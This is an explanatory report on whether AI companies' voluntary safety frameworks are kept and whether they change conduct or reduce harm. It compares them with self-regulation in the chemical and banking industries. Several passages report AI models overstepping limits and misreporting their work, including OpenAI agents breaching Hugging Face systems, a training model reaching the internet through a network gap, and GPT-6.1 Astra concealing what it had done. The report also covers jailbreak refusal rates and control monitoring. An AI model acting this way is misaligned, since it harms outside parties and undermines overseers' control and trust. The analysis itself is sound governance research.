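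Competitor clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments the companies signed, which make no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. A company could argue that rivals' models are among the "other relevant risk factors" allowed in the definition of thresholds, but someone reading the commitments in 2024 would be unlikely to have guessed that a company could meet them this way.

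The signatories of the Seoul commitments reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, but they promised to be open about changes and give their reasons. Anthropic did this when it dropped its commitment to pause. xAI and Google DeepMind did not do this for the 2025 changes that Stelling and colleagues criticised, so both companies appear to have broken the commitments on those points, even though they had published frameworks.

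### Disputes over particular releases

A company can also publish a framework and then fail to follow it. An outsider can show this only by comparing the framework with what the company did for a particular model, but the company usually holds most of the evidence.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its system card until several weeks later, in April. Critics objected that people were already using a leading model without any public account of its safety tests. Google answered that the first version was an experimental release. Google and the other Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the commitments set no deadline. Google could therefore keep that promise and still publish too late for anyone to look at the tests before the model came out. Calling the release experimental doesn't settle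 whether the delay was reasonable, since a model poses much the same risks under any label once the public can use it.

The second dispute, in February 2026, was about whether Google had tested the right model. Gallagher works with The Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the complaint, and this description of Google's replies comes from that group.

1. Google's Frontier Safety Framework includes a promise to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".
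2. On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.
3. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied.
4. After a further question, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.
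5. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

If that inference is right, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of the model's predecessor. But the timing is only circumstantial evidence. The jump in the score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a mode built for difficult problems should beat the ordinary model. Comparing the update with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer.

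Google's first answer is still weak. Its promise covers any material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model is new, and a rise in score from 31% to 85% surely qualifies. Its second answer is better, because the promise as quoted is to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. If Google ran adequate tests before the launch, it may have kept the promise. To know, outsiders would need the date and content of those tests, and according to Gallagher, Google gave neither.

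xAI's case is simpler because its framework contained a number, the 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing that limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with such models, because they act on their own more. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

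Since xAI's limit was a number, anyone could see the conflict by comparing two figures. But the limit was still open to dispute, because xAI decided after the fact which models it covered. OpenAI gave a similar answer in 2026. When critics accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, it replied that the wording was "ambiguous". In all these cases, the company that wrote the promise also decided what it meant, and nobody else had the authority to settle the question before release.

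### The AI Safety Index

The newest broad assessment of AI companies is the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

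| Company | Overall grade | Score (A is 4.0) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The top three companies in the Index also did well in the study by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI's 83% in that study and its C in the Index measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence that it took the steps it had promised, while the Index panel asked whether its safety practices were good enough. A company that promised little can keep most of its promises and still get a C.

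Only a few of the 37 indicators concern commitments a company has signed, so the Index isn't mainly a measure of compliance. Its most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. A company that rewrites a promise before having to act on it hasn't broken it, so someone who checks only the current text will find no violation. A fair record of compliance therefore has to include the promises that companies weakened or dropped.

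The panel also noticed a problem with when companies test. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of its outside testing relative to its own staff's use of the model, and it reported that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI may have lost some credit because it disclosed more than its competitors. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but the text doesn't specify whether giving a model to thousands of employees counts as deployment.

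I would treat the grades as informed opinion. The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. They couldn't verify what companies reported about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. The institute also campaigns, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could reasonably oppose that call and still keep every commitment it had signed.

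Small changes in grade between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the text of the full report still gives it a C+. This edition also added two indicators and a new panel member. The bottom of the table is more reliable, because it takes little judgment to see that Mistral had published no safety framework.

### How to write commitments that outsiders can check

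Wang and colleagues recommend that governments seeking commitments like these make them precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public verification.

A precise commitment states its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A promise to "protect children" states neither clearly. It could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or keeping young children from using it, so a company that did only one could claim to have kept the whole promise. xAI's limit on dishonesty gave a precise score but should also have specified which models it covered.

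Wang and colleagues also propose tailoring commitments to each company, or to each role in the industry, such as training models or building products on them. The White House tried this in 2024 with commitments against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms. If it had done the same in 2023, a score of zero for protecting model weights would be much easier to interpret, because only companies with weights to protect would have made that commitment.

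The third recommendation is that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment. This would have helped most in the cases above. Wang and colleagues praise a page on Anthropic's website that matches its commitments with its actions, but they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments.

A company could publish such a report without helping thieves or competitors. Suppose it had promised the White House that by 31 January each year it would publish the number of employees who can copy its unreleased model weights, and a named auditor's statement that it monitors their access. A thief would learn almost nothing from this, but anyone could check in February whether the company had kept its promise. Google could also have published the date of its additional Deep Think tests and a summary of the results.

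Wang and colleagues also want these reports to separate what a company changed because of a commitment from what it would have done anyway. These claims are harder to verify because companies have an incentive to attribute work they had already planned to their commitments. Companies could also refuse to sign a commitment that required a public report, but their refusal would at least be publicly known.

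## Have the frameworks changed what companies do, or reduced harm?

Safety frameworks have probably changed how some companies protect some models, but nobody has shown that they have reduced harm. The evidence on conduct comes mainly from a handful of decisions in 2025 and 2026. A decision is stronger evidence if the framework specified the response in advance, because the company can't have made up the reason afterwards. It is also stronger if the response was expensive, since a company might do something cheap even without a framework. Even then, the cause may have been something else, such as a new law, a rival's decision or an embarrassing accident.

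### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's policy required them if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic presented the decision as a precaution because it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but on a plain reading of the policy, that uncertainty was enough to make them mandatory.

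The protections included filters that checked questions and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These filters took a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing while its newest model still didn't need the protections. We would expect this early start if the policy mattered, because a company without the safeguards ready would have had to delay its next model.

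Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 at the lower ASL-2 standard. The two models had the same training data, and the company faced the same laws and public pressure for both. If Anthropic had added Opus 4's stricter safeguards only to impress regulators or customers, it might have added them to Sonnet 4 too. But Opus 4 was more capable, and a sensible company without a framework might also save its most expensive safeguards for the model that worries it most.

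The most direct evidence that the policy made a difference is Karnofsky's testimony. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, better than they would have without something much like the policy. He says researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy put pressure on them. Engineers then had to build the filters into the live product and keep them working as it changed. Other staff had to decide which customers deserved exemptions and get the partners that serve Anthropic's models to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, so he thinks only some of them would have done the work without a shared goal.

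He also describes a small but believable effect of publishing a report on the safeguards. When somebody proposed loosening a filter, a colleague would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Karnofsky, however, is judging a policy that he helped design and carry out. He gave this account in February 2026 while defending Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, so he had a reason to argue that public goals had motivated staff more than the threat of a pause had. Nobody can check his account against what Anthropic would have done in 2025 without the policy. In his favor, he doesn't claim a clear success, and he is unsure whether resisting jailbreaks in a few areas was worth the effort.

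He thinks the policy usefully led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, but he worries about the routine security improvements the company neglected. Staff disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought that even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the policy didn't cover such employees. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data, the measure it had worked on hardest.

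Anthropic removed the stricter reading from the policy in 2025. If a company can lower a standard to what it can manage, its compliance is weak evidence that the standard changed its behavior.

### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a simpler rule. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* specifies that this applies whether or not the company plans to release the model. The rule covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

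#### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology. Its framework therefore required safeguards before release, but OpenAI chose the safeguards and judged whether they were enough.

This is weak evidence that the frameworks had an effect. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution that year, as Bengio and colleagues reported. All three companies had frameworks, which may have caused these changes. But three careful companies might also have noticed the same danger at about the same time without frameworks, or OpenAI may not have wanted to look less careful than Anthropic, which had acted two months earlier. A comparison with a company that had an equally capable model and no framework would help to separate these explanations, but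 the leading developers had all published frameworks by then.

#### GPT-6 Astra

The framework's influence is easier to see with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already required close monitoring of training and tests in which its more capable models, from GPT-5.6 Sol upwards, used tools. After 7 August, it required this monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, for any purpose. OpenAI had assessed Sol at the lower High level, and it gave Astra's classification as the reason for the stricter rule.

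OpenAI also paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When it released the model on 3 September, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about a fifth to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

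The framework had stated the threshold and the general duty in advance, but not these particular measures. OpenAI could have argued that strong filters were sufficient without limiting access to testers. Some of its other AI agents had also broken into an outside company's systems in July, which gave it another strong reason for caution. After that, OpenAI might well have restricted a model even better at hacking, however it classified the model under its framework. The framework is a good explanation for why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than Sol, but a weaker one for why it tightened security for both.

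#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

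The framework may not have required OpenAI to cancel the release. None of its three main areas covers a model that deceives its users. The 2025 framework mentions long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, but only as research subjects that OpenAI was still developing tests for.

The rule on cybersecurity might have applied indirectly. OpenAI wrote that a model with Astra's hacking ability could cause severe harm by taking unauthorised actions, even if no user wanted it to. If GPT-6.1 Astra was equally good at hacking, its habit of overstepping instructions could have meant that the safeguards weren't adequate. OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason for holding the model back. It wrote in November only that it needed more time to meet "our safety standards".

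The decision also has an ordinary commercial explanation. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product, and thezvi reports that chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. Giving up a flagship release was still a loss, especially the day before the company's annual developers' conference. But Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had released two other models the week before. OpenAI also hoped to use the same base model for later versions, so it didn't lose everything it had spent.

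### The breaches of 2026

The break-in that preceded the Astra decision happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed similar incidents.

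All of this happened while companies were testing models, but the frameworks focused on what companies should do before release. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so no earlier model had triggered its duty to reduce cybersecurity risks during development. Meta's framework was similar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise it as saying that Meta would not release a model at its High level, and would stop development only at Critical. They list cyber operations as still "under assessment" in Anthropic's 2025 policy, whose ASL-3 standard dealt with weapons and the theft of model weights. A model could therefore be good enough at hacking to break into a real company before these rules restricted how its developer tested it.

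This gap looks quite avoidable given OpenAI's later analysis. The company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, it had adequate protection but wasn't using it in the test. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every training run and test that used tools. In August it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

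Frameworks may add to this kind of risk. They require companies to test how dangerous their models are, and realistic tests often require turning off some safeguards. OpenAI might have run the July test without a framework, since a company that sells coding models has its own reasons to measure how well they hack. But a framework that calls for dangerous tests should also state how to run them safely.

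In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got limited access to the internet through a gap in the company's network controls. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The table compares this pause with OpenAI's earlier ones.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What its framework required |
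|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use online tools, and two weeks of training for models meant for release | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | No pause that the High level clearly called for |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security standard | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Adequate safeguards during development, once a model is Critical |
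| Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The breach and the finding about Astra | The same, if the run would produce a Critical model |
| Training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days | The internet access on 20 September | The same, for any of these models at Critical |

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped valuable work although its framework hadn't clearly required it to. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after giving up its commitment to pause. Since companies sometimes pause without a clear rule requiring it, we can't assume that the frameworks caused the other pauses.

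The frameworks may still have helped in less visible ways. A company that has spent three years testing for dangerous capabilities has staff who know how, and managers who are used to hearing that a model isn't ready. That could make an emergency pause quicker and easier to agree on. But the July pause came only after outsiders had been harmed, and frameworks are meant to make companies act earlier.

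OpenAI has since changed its practice faster than its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify this. By November it was training frontier models with no live internet access, and IT之家 reports that it could stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. If OpenAI later acts as its new framework requires, that may be because the framework describes what the company was already doing.

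### Why nobody has isolated an effect on harm

A framework can lead a company to build better safeguards without preventing much harm. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to jailbreak it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But if an attacker tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, they would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. With Sol, success would be almost certain. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the true risk could be different. To estimate how much harm the improvement prevents, we would need to know how often attackers get through all the safeguards and what they do next.

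Attackers can also use another model. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues estimated that models with published weights were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A safeguard on a leading model may therefore delay a patient attacker by less than a year. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit, which is why OpenAI planned to expand access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities for defensive work first.

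In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues called the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain and found little evidence on how companies build them into their wider risk management. Their earlier update cites research showing that even leading companies often have no system for connecting incidents with their safety documents. Without such a system, it's hard to tell which safeguard failed or whether a framework had required it. The breaches of 2026 have provided more cases to study, but nobody appears to have isolated a framework's effect on harm.

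The small number of AI companies is one obstacle to measuring the frameworks' effect. Suppose six developers let a researcher choose at random which three would adopt a framework first. There are 20 possible choices, so even if the frameworks had no effect, the three early adopters would all improve more than the other three one time in 20. That is the strongest result a ranking of the companies by improvement could give, and it would be only moderately convincing. Researchers in other industries can often compare hundreds of firms.

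Careful companies are more likely to write a safety framework, and they would probably have better safeguards than other companies even without one. A comparison between Anthropic and a developer with no framework would therefore reflect differences in their staff, money and attitudes to risk, as well as any effect of the framework.

Laws and public pressure have changed alongside the frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met new requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI acknowledges that this document partly overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, so a safeguard that appears in both might exist because of the law, the voluntary promise or a combination of the two. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 is somewhat clearer evidence of a framework's effect, because it came before California adopted Senate Bill 53. But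 Anthropic already expected some regulation and had helped shape the debate about it.

The hardest problem in measuring whether frameworks reduce harm is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 2% a year without frameworks and 1% with them. Halving the risk would be a major achievement, but it would only raise the chance of ten years without a catastrophe from 82% to 90%. It would take about 227 years without a catastrophe before that record was ten times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, and by then both the models and the frameworks would have changed.

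### A better study

Researchers could learn more by comparing different risks within the same company than by comparing whole companies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. A study could examine how thoroughly each company tested its models for manipulation before and after the change, and how well the models resisted attempts to misuse them for manipulation. It could then compare the results with those for biological risks, which both frameworks covered throughout.

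For example, a company might add a risk to its framework when outside testers can get past its safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts, both for that risk and for a similar one the framework doesn't cover. A year later, the testers might succeed in 10 of 100 attempts for the added risk and 30 of 100 for the other. Successful attempts fell by 10 for the uncovered risk because the company's safeguards improved generally. They fell by 30 for the added risk, so the estimated effect of the framework is the remaining 20 fewer successes per 100 attempts.

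This estimate would be wrong if the company added the risk because it was already planning better safeguards for it. To check, an auditor would need to see the company's plans from before the change, including budgets and engineers' schedules. The company could also record what it intends to do with each new model before it learns the test results. If it delays the release or adds safeguards after finding that the model has crossed a threshold, the change from the original plan would be evidence that the framework had an effect. The auditor would have to make sure the company hadn't written an unusually careless plan to make its framework look good.

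Companies could test some parts of a framework with an experiment. They could choose at random which low-risk products get an extra outside review first, then compare how many serious faults remain at release in the two groups. They shouldn't randomise protection against biological weapons, because a failure could kill people.

To measure harm, researchers should start with events that happen often enough to count, such as agents attempting to reach systems they aren't allowed to use. OpenAI simulated this in tests based on the Hugging Face breach, where the models could try to reach forbidden targets instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This shows a difference between two models in a simulation, not the effect of a framework. But independent testers could run the same model with and without the safeguards a framework requires, and count how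 many attempts succeed.

If companies also used a common definition of such incidents and let outsiders check their records, researchers could see whether successful attempts became rarer in ordinary testing after a framework changed. They could then connect a company's promise to a safeguard, and that safeguard to fewer breaches. To extend the result to catastrophes, they would still have to assume that measures that stop common incidents also stop rare and much worse ones.

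## What did flexible and voluntary programmes achieve in other industries?

Voluntary programmes in other industries have usually achieved little on their own, and members of the best-studied one may have done worse than similar companies outside it. State laws that required factories to plan how to cut toxic chemicals, but let them choose the measures, worked better. When regulators let banks calculate their own risks, the banks tended to underestimate them.

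The evidence from other industries is stronger than any on AI safety frameworks, because researchers could follow thousands of factories or loans for years and compare those inside a programme with those outside it.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, since most people didn't distinguish one company from another. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

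Responsible Care worked much like today's safety frameworks. It listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and chose how to meet them. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

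King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals every year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

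King and Lenox weighted each chemical that a facility emitted by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year. A facility that emitted more than that counted as dirty, even if its total was small.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members improved at about the same rate as before.

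In a stricter test that accounted for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Its result depended only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it wasn't very informative. King and Lenox concluded that they had no evidence the programme helped its members, but were cautious about saying it had harmed them.

They also considered an explanation more favourable to the programme. It may have drawn public attention to companies that stayed out, forcing them to clean up. In that case, the programme reduced pollution among non-members, but those reductions would count against it in a comparison with members. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which gave non-members another reason to cut pollution faster.

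### How self-selection misleads

Companies chose whether to join the association, so members' and non-members' emissions might have changed at different rates even without the programme. This can make the programme look more or less effective than it was.

- If the companies that join are already replacing old equipment, they might cut emissions by 7% a year anyway. The programme does nothing, yet its members improve almost twice as fast as everyone else.
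- If the companies that join have old plants that are hard to clean up, they might manage only 1% a year alone, and 3% with the programme's advice. The programme triples their rate of improvement, yet they still look worse than everyone else.

Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, so the second kind of distortion was a real possibility. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove it with a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

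To do this, they needed reasons for a plant to be in the programme that had nothing to do with how hard that plant was to clean up. Economists call these instrumental variables. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a New Jersey plant might make it worthwhile for Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing had changed there. For companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other facts, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

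After this correction, Responsible Care looked worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that plants in the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

There are two reasons to be less certain of that number. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, measured pollution per employee and found an increase of 7% to 9% in only some of its calculations. The method also assumes that a company's plants don't learn from each other. If Dow discovered a cleaner process in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, events in New Jersey would directly affect pollution at the Louisiana plant, and the estimate would be wrong. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

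King and Lenox suggest that joining could make a company pollute more because membership works as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a company can show a court or a journalist that it was following accepted practice. If membership also makes careless companies look like careful ones, outsiders put less pressure on the careless ones, which can then make less effort to limit pollution.

Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that this way of measuring, which first predicts who joins and then estimates the effect of joining, may leave out part of a programme's effect. For example, a programme might work mainly by persuading companies to appoint senior environmental managers. A researcher who treated those managers as evidence that a company was already green would subtract the programme's main benefit. This is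 a good reason not to read "no effect" too literally, but it doesn't explain as easily why members did worse.

These results also come from an earlier version of Responsible Care. When the Duke Chronicle reported the criticism in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without such certification.

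### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the voluntary 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The programme reached the second target a year early.

But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. A company whose releases had been falling by 10% a year since 1988 would have cut them by 34% by 1992 and 52% by 1995, meeting both targets without doing anything new. Separate rules also forced companies to phase out some of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

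Researchers who tried to separate the programme's effect from these trends disagree about whether it had any effect. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list work by Khanna and Damon, and by Bi and Khanna, as arguing that such programmes are quite effective. They list Gamper-Rabindran's work and two studies by Vidovic and a different Khanna as finding them "ineffective at best".

It also isn't clear how voluntary 33/50 was. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that companies took part partly in the hope of lighter enforcement, and to avoid boycotts and stricter rules. They found no sign that companies did it to market themselves as green. The EPA didn't officially offer lighter enforcement, but some governments openly reward companies for taking part in such programmes, as Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, a certified company can delay inspections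 and potential fines. If Innes and Sam are right, whatever 33/50 achieved depended partly on a regulator that could have inspected and fined the same companies anyway.

### Laws that required a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws with management-based rules, which required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk.

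*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those subject to these laws with those elsewhere. The factories that had to plan made larger cuts in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent instead of treating the waste it leaves behind.

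Self-selection is less of a problem here than with Responsible Care, because factories couldn't opt out of state law. But states chose whether to pass a planning law, and those whose voters care about pollution may have been more likely to pass one. Factories in those states may also face more local pressure to pollute less, even without the law.

Another difficulty is that factories report their own releases. A factory that uses more than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year has to report it. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting, and its releases of that chemical seem to drop to zero. Bennear therefore also examined whether factories under planning laws reported fewer chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on the same kind of state programme, points out that closer supervision may also push reported releases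 up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A factory that expects an inspection might report pollution it would otherwise have left out.

The checks on the plans could be quite light. In Massachusetts, where carrying out the plan was voluntary, a state-certified planner had to approve it. Such a law can still have an effect, most likely because toxic waste is often expensive raw material that a company bought and threw away. A manager who has to record where every chemical goes may find savings that nobody had looked for, and will then carry out the plan without being required to.

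That would also explain the limits of such laws. Planning helps most when the company benefits from what it discovers. If the company finds a danger that would be expensive to fix and mostly threatens other people, it has no such reason to act.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators gave companies a different kind of freedom, closer to what AI companies have when they test their own models. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older rules, the amount of capital required depended on broad categories of loans. An international agreement called Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own statistical models instead. These models estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and a lower estimate means the bank needs less capital.

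Suppose a bank lends €100 million, and the standard rule requires €8 million of capital. If the bank's own model rates the borrowers as fairly safe, the requirement might fall to €5 million, and the bank can use the other €3 million to support more lending. The argument for this system was that a bank knows its borrowers better than any regulator does, but the bank also profits if its model is too optimistic.

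German supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it this way, and banks switched their loans over in stages. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could therefore compare loans covered by the banks' own models with loans still under the standard rule.

The models that banks gave the regulator underestimated the default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, if a model predicted that 10 borrowers in 1,000 would default, the actual number would be 15 to 20. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than other loans, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about a risk the models left out. Banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it.

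Honest modelling errors could explain why some banks underestimated risk, but not easily why they underestimated it more where doing so was more profitable, or why the interest rates they charged reflected risk more accurately than their models did. Supervisors' approval didn't prevent this, because supervisors could check whether a model was built sensibly, but the bank chose which of many sensible models to submit.

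### When self-regulation did better

The table compares these programmes and adds ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment.

| Programme | What the company decided | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Targets and methods | The company itself | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase |
| 33/50 | Whether to join and how to make the cuts | Nobody checked the pledges, but releases were public | Disputed |
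| ISO 14001 | Its own environmental goals | Independent certifiers | Further improvement by companies that were already better |
| State planning laws | Goals and measures | In Massachusetts, a certified planner | Larger cuts in toxic releases |
| Bank risk models | How to estimate its risk | Supervisors, before the model came into use | Banks understated their risk |

Outside checks seem to help. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined ISO 14001 at thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records than others, and that they improved further after adopting it. Darnall and Sides (2008) combined earlier evaluations of voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants overall improved no more than non-participants, and that programmes in which companies monitored themselves did worse. *When Are Voluntary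 Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), a much larger analysis covering 103 studies of 23 programmes, found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental performance.

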